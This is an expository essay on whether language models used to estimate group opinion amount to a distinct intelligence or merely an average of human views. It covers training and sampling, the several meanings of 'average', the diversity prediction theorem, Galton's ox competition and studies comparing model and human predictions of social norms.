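# Can an AI System That Aggregates Many People's Views Be an Intelligence of Its Own, or Only an Average?

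## Models trained on human text and the dispute about their views

Large language models are computer programs that learn to generate text from documents written by a great many people. For the past few years, researchers and market-research firms have used them to find out what groups of people think. A user can ask a model to estimate the average answer to a survey question, to answer as a particular respondent would, or to condense a pile of comments into one statement. An AI system used in these ways is an opinion-modelling system, and any single result computed from many people's views is an aggregate. On some tasks, these systems now predict a group's judgement more accurately than nearly all of the group's own members. People disagree about whether that makes them an intelligence distinct from the people they learned from, or only a convenient average of those people. The answer depends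 partly on how developers build the models and how researchers question them.

### How a model learns from many authors

The first stage of training is called pre-training. Developers collect an enormous number of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, mention books, news articles, computer code and conversations on web forums. The developers cut the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. For each prediction, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to reduce this penalty, and repeats the process over the whole collection.

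Suppose a yes-or-no question appears often in the documents, and 70% of the writers answer "yes" and 30% "no". If the earlier text gives no clue about the writer, the model gets the lowest average penalty by assigning 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no". If it assigned all the probability to "yes", its penalty would be infinite the first time a writer answered "no". The 70-to-30 distribution is a mixture, an average of many people's distributions over answers, and drawing from it is like asking a person picked at random.

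Usually, though, the earlier text does give clues. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires modeling Obama, and that continuing a forum argument requires modeling each participant's goals and style. They compare the pre-trained model to an author who has to understand many characters, which they call personas. Changing the description of the speaker changes the prediction, and much opinion research with these systems relies on this.

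The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and most of the others on about 22 trillion. About 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens are synthetic, meaning generated by software, so "trained on human text" is now a loose description.

To write a reply, the software draws a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Before each draw, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the 70-to-30 split is unchanged. At T = 0.5 it becomes roughly 84 to 16, at T = 2 roughly 60 to 40, and as T approaches 0 the model gives the mode, the most probable answer, every time. So a researcher who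 asks the same model the same question a hundred times may record a divided public or a unanimous one depending on the temperature, which is unrelated to public opinion.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues documents, which is not quite the same as answering questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple way to get answers from it, which is to start the text with a scene-setting preamble and some sample dialogue between a user and an assistant, then let the model continue the assistant's part. Developers then use post-training to shape how the model answers and behaves. People write example replies or rate the model's replies, and training makes the preferred kinds of reply more likely. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put the number of employees who rate outputs in the tens of thousands.

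Post-training uses far less data than pre-training. For Olmo 3 7B, an open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training and 45 billion of post-training, which is less than 1% as much. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe post-training as refining one persona out of the many, the "Assistant" that users talk to. They are unsure how complete this account is, and leave open whether a model has sources of agency outside the Assistant.

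Some post-training does not rely on human ratings. The K2 team trained separate versions of its largest model for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each version acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and training favoured the behaviour that had succeeded. The team then merged the versions into one model.

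### Ways of asking a model about opinion

The simplest method is direct estimation, in which the researcher asks the model what a group's average answer, or its spread of answers, would be. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They asked each model to imagine that a number of people in the United States had rated a scenario from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and to reply with only the average rating, to two decimals. They put each scenario to each model five times and compared the mean of the replies with human ratings. They set the temperature to 0.5 for GPT-4.5, on OpenAI's scale of 0 to 2, and to 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's scale of 0 to 1.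 They could not set it for GPT-5.

With simulated respondents, the researcher, not the model, computes the aggregate. The researcher describes a person in the prompt, asks the model to answer as that person would, repeats this for many descriptions and tallies the answers like a poll. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* recaps the survey company's first study on the subject, which tested the simplest version of the method. The company turned the demographic traits and party identity of each of 1,500 of its own respondents into a paragraph. It then asked GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, how someone like that would answer questions on approval of Donald Trump and the party vote for Congress, and a new question about housing and zoning.

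A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from data about one real person. Each twin can be compared with its real counterpart, which is a stricter test than comparing totals. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, made 14,000 digital twins from the European Social Survey, 500 for each of 28 countries, and held back every real person's answers to 15 attitude questions as the benchmark. They note that synthetic respondents became commercial products far faster than evidence for judging them accumulated. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, discusses simulated focus groups for political campaigns. At the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that surveys of digital twins estimated the public mood poorly.

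Some designs combine the two methods. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), each simulated person gives a distribution, the share of a demographic group that would choose each answer, instead of casting one vote.

Researchers can also read a model's probabilities directly instead of its written reply. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, did this for 35 models and 4,407 short statements. If a model assigned a 90% probability to agreeing that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", they counted 90% of an imaginary population as agreeing. In a separate analysis, they used the same probabilities to treat the model as a single respondent, with its more likely answer as its vote.

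They also asked two questions about every statement: whether the respondent agrees with it, and whether most other people would. The second answer is a second-order belief, a belief about what others believe. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, disagreed with the saying about showing up and correctly predicted that most people would agree with it. On average, a model's two answers differed in this way about 10% of the time. A tester who asks only one of the questions cannot tell whether the model is reporting what other people think or answering in the first person.

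All of these methods rely on what the model absorbed in training, whereas tools that summarise submitted views start from text that participants have just written. For instance, a council with 2,000 comments on a new bus route could put them into a prompt and ask for the main positions, or for a statement that most of the writers could accept. The Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, which presents an article by 28 scientists, includes summarising different opinions and finding consensus in its list of the technology's possible benefits. The scientists also warn that a model's replies may leave out views that are rare online, so that readers see agreement where there is none. The council can check for this by rereading the comments, but nobody can do the same with a direct estimate, because the people who wrote the text behind it are unnamed.

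### The two arguments

People draw opposite conclusions from systems like these, and seldom set out their reasoning step by step. The premises that follow are reconstructions. The argument for a distinct intelligence runs:

1. What a group thinks is a fact, which someone can predict well or badly.
2. The model predicts it better than individuals do.
3. A system that beats every member of a group at a cognitive task is more than an average of the members.

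The conclusion is that the model has an intelligence of its own, which no single contributor to its training text supplied.

Premise 1 requires that there be something to be right about. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) contrasts a count of ballots, which will one day exist and settle a forecast, with the share of likely voters who would choose a candidate today, which he regards as a "fuzzy psychological aggregate". Strimling and colleagues fixed the fact by defining what the group thinks as the mean of its members' ratings. The best-known support for premise 2 is their finding that GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to that mean than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. Premise 3 extends to a machine what people already say about groups. The scientists in the Max Planck account use "collective intelligence" for a group's ability to achieve what no member, even an expert,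 could achieve alone.

This argument draws on writers who call the models collective knowledge. Vasilaki's *In Dialogue with Intelligence* (2025) calls the systems she converses with "CK", for Collective Knowledge. For her, the name evokes "many voices, made promptable", with the contradictions and omissions of the source material left in. She describes CK as "a chorus of humanity", capable of both mimicry and new synthesis. Her thesis is more modest than the conclusion above. She locates part of the intelligence in the exchange between model and person, and holds that the insight happens in the person.

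The argument against a distinct intelligence runs:

1. The model's outputs are averages of human views.
2. An average of other people's views is nobody's standpoint.
3. Without a standpoint there is no distinct intelligence, only a summary.

Here, a standpoint is a set of judgements that a system holds as its own, rather than a report of what others hold. "Average" is less precise, since people use the word for a mean, a mode or a mixture.

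Both sides of the dispute describe models as collective. Farrell and colleagues stress that models let people use information that others have accumulated, but they conclude that nobody should view the models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare models to markets. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know and is useful to people who know none of the details, yet nobody takes it for the market's opinion. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval", and *AI as Social Technology* treats it as a category error to think of them as self-motivated agents in the making. The argument these writers make does not strictly depend on the premise about averages. Farrell and colleagues say that models reorganise and reconstruct what people wrote as well as summarising it, but lack the capacity to act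 on a changing world, revise models of it and form new goals.

The usual illustration of the premise about averages is a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who also led AI at Tesla. In November 2024, after someone suggested asking an AI how to run the government, he replied that people have an inflated sense of what "asking an AI" means. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying that the user is really asking "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler". Data labellers are paid to write and rate example replies in post-training, so Karpathy meant an average of those workers, not of the millions of people who wrote the pre-training text.

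The labellers also work under instructions. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*, Karpathy compared the government question to paying "Mary from Ohio" $10 for half an hour of research, on condition that she follow the company's 100-page guide to answering such questions. He said that chatbots call a controversial topic "a debated question" because the guide told labellers to write that. Companies also hire specialists as labellers, including physicians for medical questions and mathematicians for mathematics.

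Karpathy qualified the claim with the words "roughly speaking (and today)", which appear in the longer quotation in the blog post *Wisdom of the crowds, or lowest common denominator?*, and he added that such a system can still be very useful. A year later, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, he wrote that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards had become the major new stage of training in 2025. In that stage a model practises on tasks such as mathematics and code puzzles, receives rewards from an automatic check, and develops problem-solving strategies that no labeller wrote out for it.

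## What it means to call an output an average

The argument against a distinct intelligence assumes that a model's outputs are averages of human views. The word "average" can refer to a mean, a mode, a mixture, or a prediction about people nobody has asked, and a model can produce one of these without producing the others. Suppose five people rate how appropriate an act is, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and answer 0, 1, 8, 8 and 9.

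### Four things called an average

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, here 26/5 = 5.2. Nobody in the group holds that view, and the nearest rating anyone gave is 8.

The mixture is a distribution, not a single number. It gives 0, 1 and 9 a probability of 0.2 each and gives 8 a probability of 0.4. A random draw from it misses the mean by 3.76 points on average. People can also be uncertain or changeable, so that each has a distribution of their own. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, a study of models that learn chess from records of human games, write the mixture as

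f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

where k is the number of people and f₁(y|x) is the probability that person 1 gives answer y to question x.

The mode is the most common answer, 8. It doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are. If the people who said 0 and 1 had said 6 and 7, the mode would still be 8, but the mean would rise to 7.6.

A conditional estimate is a prediction of how people of a certain kind would answer a certain question. Suppose the 0 and the 1 came from the only two people over 70. A sensible estimate would be low for another person over 70 and high for a 30-year-old. But arithmetic on the five numbers can't produce an estimate for a 50-year-old, or for an act that none of the five has rated. Those estimates require a rule that connects descriptions of people and acts with ratings, and the rule may be a bad one.

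Zhang and colleagues point out that after about the fifteenth move of a chess game, the possible games are so numerous that a model's training records are very unlikely to include a given position. The model must still assign probabilities to the next move, and it cannot do this by averaging what players did in that position if no player ever reached it.

The mean, the mixture and the mode are calculated from existing answers, whereas a conditional estimate can be wrong about the group. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) measured this error in 45 models. It combined 20 datasets, on topics from moral dilemmas to economic choices, and had each model predict how a described group's answers were spread over the options. A score of 100 meant a perfect match, and 0 meant doing no better than giving every option the same probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and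 ten models scored below 0.

### What a model computes, before and after post-training

Pre-training pushes a model's probabilities towards the mixture, as in the earlier yes-or-no example. Zhang and colleagues show that the match is exact in an ideal case, where data is unlimited, the model can fit any pattern, and every person is equally likely to answer every question. But in real text, someone who posts a thousand comments counts about a thousand times as much as someone who posts one, and people who never write don't count at all. The model also adjusts to clues about the speaker, so its output is a conditional estimate in the form of a mixture.

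A model that had learned the five ratings perfectly would reply "8" 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and its replies would average 5.2 over a long run. *Transcendence* also proves that such a mixture can never give better answers than the best person in it. At a temperature of 0.25, the model would reply "8" 84% of the time, and its replies would average 7.3. Near 0, every reply would be "8". A researcher who averages many replies at a low temperature therefore gets a number somewhere between the group's mean and its mode, depending on the temperature.

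Post-training can have much the same effect even when the user leaves the temperature alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this to the people who rate replies, who tend to prefer familiar text. They treat the reward for a reply as its real merit plus α times the logarithm of the probability that the pre-trained model gave it. Training pushes the reward up, but with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the pre-trained model. In the best solution to this trade-off, the probability of a reply is proportional to

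(pre-trained probability)^γ × exp(merit/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If all the replies have equal merit, only the first factor matters, and it has the same effect as a temperature of 1/γ. With α three times as large as β, γ is 4, and the model that learned the five ratings replies "8" 84% of the time, as before. *Verbalized Sampling* checks that α is above zero using 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters still found the more familiar reply more helpful. The paper estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pre-trained model is used to measure familiarity.

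The second factor matters as much for the premise about averages. With γ at 4, the rating 8 starts with 16 times the weight of the rating 9. But if training rewards "9" more than "8" by over about 2.8β, "9" becomes the most probable reply, although only one person in five gave it. So a post-trained model's most probable answer may be the one the labellers liked, or the one the company instructed them to like in its guide, rather than the one people wrote most often. This is closer to what Karpathy was describing.

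Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether post-trained models can answer with stated probabilities. They told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and repeated the request 200 times at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When they asked for an even split between the two ends of a five-point scale, it gave the same end all 200 times. In some of these tests, the model assigned so much probability to its top answer that recovering a 70-to-30 split would take a temperature of about 17, while OpenAI's maximum is 2.

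The same researchers compared three small open models with their pre-trained versions. They measured total variation distance, the share of a model's probability that would have to move to match the mixture. It averaged about 0.2 before post-training and between 0.34 and 0.54 after, so the pre-trained models were closer to the mixture, though they didn't match it well either. One of the three, Mistral 7B, became much worse even though its developers describe its post-training as imitation of example replies, without a stage based on human ratings. So the raters' preference for familiar text can't be the whole explanation.

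*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in a larger open model, Qwen3-14B. Ten replies to the same question fell into an average of 9.26 clusters before post-training and 3.58 after. The clusters depend on shared wording, so two phrasings of one opinion can count as two, and the figures probably overstate how many opinions the pre-trained model expressed. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some models, on some datasets, give more varied answers than people do.

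Narrowing the output to the most common answer does little harm when nearly everyone agrees, because that answer is then almost the same as the full mix of views. Hu and colleagues found that post-training improved predictions on such questions but worsened them on questions that divide people.

### Asking for the mean itself

A post-trained model that gives only one answer may still have information about the spread. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the 70-to-30 distribution instead of drawing from it, it wrote down 0.70 and 0.30, but the prompt contained those numbers. Their test on 100 questions from Pew surveys was harder because the model had to supply the numbers itself. Its written estimates of how Americans had answered were off by a total variation distance of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when the researchers tallied 100 simulated respondents per question.

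Direct estimation of a mean works the same way. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the average rating of the act, and it answers "6", which is off by 0.8. The model has produced a conditional estimate of the mean. It did not calculate the mean from the five ratings, because it had no access to them.

It is also closer to the mean than any of the five people, the nearest of whom is 2.8 away. That is easy to do, because any guess between 2.4 and 8 would be closer than all five, including 4.5, the midpoint of the scale, which anyone could guess without knowing what the act was. The more a group splits into two camps, the easier it is for an outsider to be closer to its mean than any member is.

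### Why a mean can be better than the people in it

To call something "only an average" suggests that it is about as good as a typical member of the group. For estimates of a quantity this is usually too harsh, and the reason is a short piece of algebra. Let x be one person's answer, m the mean of all the answers and t the true value. Each person's error splits into two parts:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

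Squaring both sides gives

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average this over everyone in the group. The middle term vanishes, because the differences between the answers and their own mean add up to zero. What remains, after moving one term across, is

(m − t)² = average of (x − t)² − average of (x − m)²

The squared error of the crowd's average answer equals the average squared error of the individual answers minus the variance of those answers. The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. Krogh and Vedelsby had already derived the same equation for committees of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, in a more general form that can give some members more weight than others.

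Suppose the five numbers are guesses at a quantity whose true value is 7. The squared errors are 49, 36, 1, 1 and 4, which average 18.2. The variance of the guesses is 14.96. The mean, 5.2, is off by 1.8, so its squared error is 3.24, which equals the average squared error minus the variance (18.2 − 14.96).

The expected squared error of a single draw from the mixture is also 18.2. So the theorem gives the exact difference between two of the things called an average. The mean's squared error is lower than the expected squared error of a randomly chosen person's answer by the variance. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the mean also beats a random pick, on average, under any strictly convex measure of error (roughly, one where each further step from the truth adds more error than the step before), but the advantage equals the variance only for squared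 error.

The mean can still be less accurate than some individuals. In the example, the two people who guessed 8 were closer to the true value, 7, than the mean was. Disagreement is also not good in itself, since five people who all guess 7 have no variance and no error. The variance measures how much of the individual error cancels out. If everyone guesses too high by the same amount, nothing cancels and the mean is as wrong as they are. Krogh and Vedelsby remark that a million identical networks provide no more information than one.

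They also point out that people can calculate the variance without knowing the true value, which is a practical advantage. Since a squared error can't be negative, the average individual squared error can't be smaller than the variance. Whatever the five people were guessing at, their squared errors must average at least 14.96.

### Galton's ox

The best-known example is a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, England, which the statistician Francis Galton described in *Vox Populi* (1907), published in the journal *Nature*. Visitors paid sixpence for a card and wrote down what they thought a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The best guesses won prizes. Galton borrowed the cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and put the remaining 787 in order.

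Galton took the median, the guess in the middle of the ordered list, rather than the mean, because a majority of the competitors would reject any other figure as too high or too low. The median was 1,207 pounds, 9 pounds (0.8%) more than the ox's weight of 1,198. Galton thought this "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than one might have expected.

Galton's published figures contain small mistakes. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that the median guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean guess, which Galton gave only after a reader asked about it, was also 1,197 to the nearest pound.

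The guesses had a standard deviation of about 61.9 pounds, so their variance was about 3,830. Because the crowd's error was zero, the theorem implies that the average individual squared error was also about 3,830, which means a typical competitor was off by about 62 pounds. According to Wallis, only one of the 787 people guessed the exact weight. The mean tied with that winner, but nobody would credit the pile of entry cards with skill at judging cattle, because the cancellation of individual errors can by itself make a mean more accurate than nearly everyone in the group.

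F. H. Perry-Coste, writing to *Nature* from Cornwall, objected that most entrants in such competitions were butchers, farmers and others who judged cattle for a living. He argued that Galton had therefore recorded the opinion of experts, not of the people. Galton (1907) replied in *Ballot Box* that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were too wild to be expert ones, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this. He suggested adding a line for "Occupation" to the cards. Perry-Coste's objection also applies to training text, because an aggregate can only be as representative as the people who contributed to it.

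### An accurate mean of a divided group

All 787 competitors were estimating the ox's weight, which was a fact regardless of what anyone guessed. People who rate an act are usually giving their own views rather than estimating the same quantity. In the example, two of the five people strongly disapprove of an act that the other three find perfectly fine.

Although 5.2 is the group's correct mean rating, it describes the group poorly. Five people who answer 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6 have the same mean, but their variance is 0.16, compared with the first group's 14.96. An office manager who reads 5.2 as mild acceptance and allows the act would be right about the second group, but two of the five people in the first group would be appalled.

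Galton disliked the mean for a related reason. In the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of his biography of Galton, the statistician Karl Pearson quotes Galton's complaint that the mean "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". One juror who wants absurdly high damages can greatly raise the jury's mean. Galton recommended the median to juries and councils, arguing that removing any one value shifts the median by only half a place in the order.

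Removing one answer shifts the median by only half a place in the ranking. This changes its value little when answers bunch in the middle, as the guesses about the ox did, but it can change it a lot when a group has two camps. The median of the five ratings is 8. If one of the people who said 8 leaves, the median drops to 4.5, halfway between 1 and 8, while the mean drops only from 5.2 to 4.5. As long as one camp is larger, the median and the mode reflect only that camp's view, and the mean falls between the two camps and reflects neither.

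Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues report that 12 of the 21 people who judged the saying that eighty percent of success is showing up agreed with it. "People agree" correctly states the mode but leaves out the other nine people, whose answers are included only in the distribution.

### How far the premise holds

A pre-trained model's probabilities are roughly an average of what many writers would say, with each writer weighted by how much they wrote and how well they fit the context. When a researcher tallies the answers of simulated respondents, the result is also an average, but of a model's replies rather than human views.

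Most of the single replies that people read are not averages. A chatbot's reply to a question of opinion is one answer, often close to a mode, and the rewards used in post-training may have moved it away from anything most people think. When a system directly estimates a group's mean, it predicts the average rather than calculating it from the ratings, so it can be wrong, for example by giving 6 when the mean is 5.2.

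The case against a distinct intelligence can be reworded to accommodate this correction. An estimate of what other people think is still about other people, and making one does not require a view of one's own, just as a person can predict an election without voting in it. This argument is harder to apply to replies shaped by rewards. Such a reply may match no group's opinion, so it is hard to dismiss as a summary of one, and whether it expresses a standpoint needs a separate argument.

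## Predicting a group's judgement better than its members do

The argument for a distinct intelligence begins with the premises that what a group thinks is a fact someone can predict well or badly, and that models predict it better than individuals do. The best-known evidence is Strimling and colleagues' study of everyday norms. Its main result is correct, but it depends on what the researchers asked participants to do.

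### The 555 scenarios

The human ratings came from a January 2023 survey of 555 people in the United States. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and aimed for a balance of gender, age, political ideology and education. Each participant rated 50 scenarios, made by combining ten behaviours with five situations. The paper reports about 40 ratings per scenario, although 555 people each rating 50 of the 555 scenarios would give an average of 50. The median standard error of the means was 0.32, so a typical mean was probably within about a third of a point of the mean from a very large survey of similar people.

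The researchers queried GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and three other models that August. They scored each model by the average distance between its estimate and the mean human rating for each scenario, and scored each person's ratings the same way. Because each person had rated only 50 scenarios, they also compared every person with every model on just those 50, and the results hardly changed.

People could answer only in whole numbers, while the models could use two decimals. If the mean is 5.39, the closest a person can get is 5. The researchers therefore scored the models twice, once on their original answers and once on those answers rounded to whole numbers.

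| Model | R² | Mean error, decimals | People outperformed, decimals | Mean error, whole numbers | People outperformed, whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 0.95 | 96.0% |

So the claim that GPT-4.5 beat every participant depends on the decimals. With whole numbers, it beat 553 of the 555. The paper's abstract puts GPT-4.5's decimal result next to the whole-number results of the other three, which makes its lead over them look larger than it was.

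R² is the share of the variation in the human means that a straight line through the model's estimates accounts for. It misses some kinds of error, so a model that rated every scenario exactly one point too high would have an R² of 1 and a mean error of 1. GPT-5 had the highest R² but only the third-lowest error because its estimates rose and fell most closely with the human means but were less accurately placed on the scale. Claude Sonnet 4 had a different problem in that its answers clustered at a few values, such as 2.35, 4.25 and 7.85.

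### Errors that the models share

Strimling and colleagues listed the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 was furthest from the human mean, and looked up the other models' errors on the same ten. Six of the scenarios are below. A minus sign means that the model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did.

| Scenario | Human mean | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
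| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

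The researchers suggest that three of the models treated reading in church as a private activity that might disturb a service, while the participants thought of hymns, prayers and scripture. Mumbling sounds rude, but in a cinema it is the most considerate way to talk to the person in the next seat. Novels and films may make kissing at the movies seem more acceptable than it is to others in the audience. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers present them as speculation, and they don't cover everything in the table. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake about reading in church, and only GPT-4.5 had serious trouble with waving to a friend.

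Over all 555 scenarios, the models' errors were correlated, with correlations ranging from 0.29 between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.60 between GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this comes from the survey and not from the models. If the 40 people who rated a scenario happened to be unusually strict, every model would seem too lenient about it. But given the standard errors, this should add only about 0.1 to each correlation. Most of the correlation comes from the models, so four models agreeing about a norm is much weaker evidence than four independent sources agreeing.

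### Counting honest answers as errors

The main objection to the study is that the researchers asked the models for the average rating but asked people for their own. Someone who sees nothing wrong with kissing at the movies, but knows that many others do, would answer 9. The researchers would count this as an error of 4.43 points, although the person may understand the norm without sharing it.

The published figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. A standard error of 0.32 with 40 ratings implies that the ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of 0.32 × √40, or about 2 points. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a typical participant who answered honestly would have been about 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.6 points, from the mean. A model with twice GPT-4.5's error would still have beaten that participant.

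Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, state the condition in general terms. If one member's own answer serves as an estimate of the group's mean, its expected squared error is s², the variance of opinion in the group. A model's expected squared error is b² + v, where b is its bias (how far off its replies are on average) and v is the variance of its replies. The model is the better estimator whenever

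b² + v < s²

For a typical norm scenario, s² is about 4, so a model that always gives nearly the same reply will beat a randomly chosen person, on average, if its bias is under 2 points. This is why the midpoint guess beat all five raters in the earlier example.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the bias runs the other way. In his blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), he calls the game "rigged in favor of humans", because what people typically say defines the right answers. He has a point, since each participant's rating is part of the mean used to score it. But with 40 raters, one rating moves the mean by only a fortieth of its distance from the mean of the others. This advantage is tiny compared with the penalty participants incur for having their own opinions.

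Strimling and colleagues address the difference between the tasks by arguing that people who judge appropriateness are mainly reporting a norm they believe others share, rather than a personal preference. Someone who gives fighting in church a 0, for example, is probably not just expressing a taste. If this argument is right, people's ratings were already estimates of the group's standard, and the comparison is fair.

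The reply is probably right about some scenarios and wrong about others. The researchers wrote the prompt to match the participants' task, and its reference to a "subjective 'impression' or 'feeling'" for what is appropriate sounds more like a request for a reaction than for a forecast. People can also separate their own view from a forecast of other people's when asked to. In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, 89% of the people who judged the statement "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic" agreed with it, but everyone who judged it thought that most other people would agree. So 11% disagreed while correctly reporting what the majority thought. If the survey had recorded only their own answers, they would have seemed unaware of that consensus. The statement isn't about a norm, however, so the result doesn't show how people rate kissing at the movies. Finding that out requires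 asking people to estimate the average.

### When people estimate the average too

In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), the same team asked 320 people to estimate American norms for the same 555 scenarios, and gave six models the same task. They used the ratings from the earlier survey as the benchmark.

The models clearly outperformed the average person, so the difference between the tasks can't explain all of their lead in the first study. But this finding is more modest than the earlier one, because beating the average person is much easier than beating 96% or more of people.

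Even when asked for a population average, people often gave extreme answers, as if each behaviour were simply right or wrong. This gives the researchers' earlier reply some support, since people seem to treat "how appropriate is this?" and "how appropriate do people think this is?" as nearly the same question. But it also suggests that part of their difficulty was with estimating averages, not with knowing the norms. Suppose 70% of a group rate an act 1 and the other 30% rate it 8. The mean is 3.1, so a person who answers 1 knows what most of the group thinks but is still off by 2.1 points. Averages of divided opinion lie towards the middle of the scale, and a model that has learned this has an advantage over people who know the norms just as well. A test that asked people and models to order scenarios from least to most appropriate would remove much of that advantage.

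People's errors also differed from person to person, so averaging their estimates made them much more accurate. Averaging several models' estimates helped little, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Combinations of people and models substantially outperformed either alone. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) reports a similar pattern for bias. Averaging within groups of models reduced their biases but left significant ones, whereas weighted averages in groups that included people reduced the biases to non-significant levels.

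The success of the combinations matters for the premise because it shows that the 320 people, taken together, had information about American norms that the models lacked, even though most of them would individually have been less accurate than a model. If the models had already contained all that information, adding people's estimates would have helped little.

Amin and colleagues also gave people and models the same task, but with offensive language instead of manners. For each of 120 online comments, at least 50 Americans from a particular group, such as women, had said whether they personally found it toxic. Other people, and the models, then estimated what percentage of that group would find it toxic. A single estimate from a GPT model had a lower mean squared error than a single person's estimate, whether the group was women, men or non-binary people. The human estimates tended to be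 too low.

A single model estimate was about as accurate as a tally of three to five direct answers from members of the group. That is useful to someone who can collect only three answers, but tallies that small are imprecise. When a group is evenly split over a comment, a tally of four answers has a standard error of 25 percentage points, while a tally of 50 has one of about 7, so a proper survey is still much more accurate than the model.

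People still did significantly better than most of the models at one task, predicting how the judgements of men and non-binary people would differ from one comment to the next. Amin and colleagues also found that the error of one open model, GPT-OSS:120B, rose steadily as they narrowed the target group by adding characteristics. They attribute the rise to sparse or stereotyped training text. Some of the rise may come from the benchmark, since a narrower group has fewer raters and therefore a noisier mean.

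Letting models reason at length before answering did not reliably improve their estimates and sometimes made them much worse. The written reasoning suggests this happened because models drifted from estimating how many people would call a comment toxic to checking the comment against a definition of toxicity. People in the norm study did something similar when they gave a verdict instead of an average.

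### A test that most models lost

Nguyen and colleagues' results seem to contradict all this. They asked both the models and 2,046 people for their own view and for what they thought most people's view was. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, and Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third.

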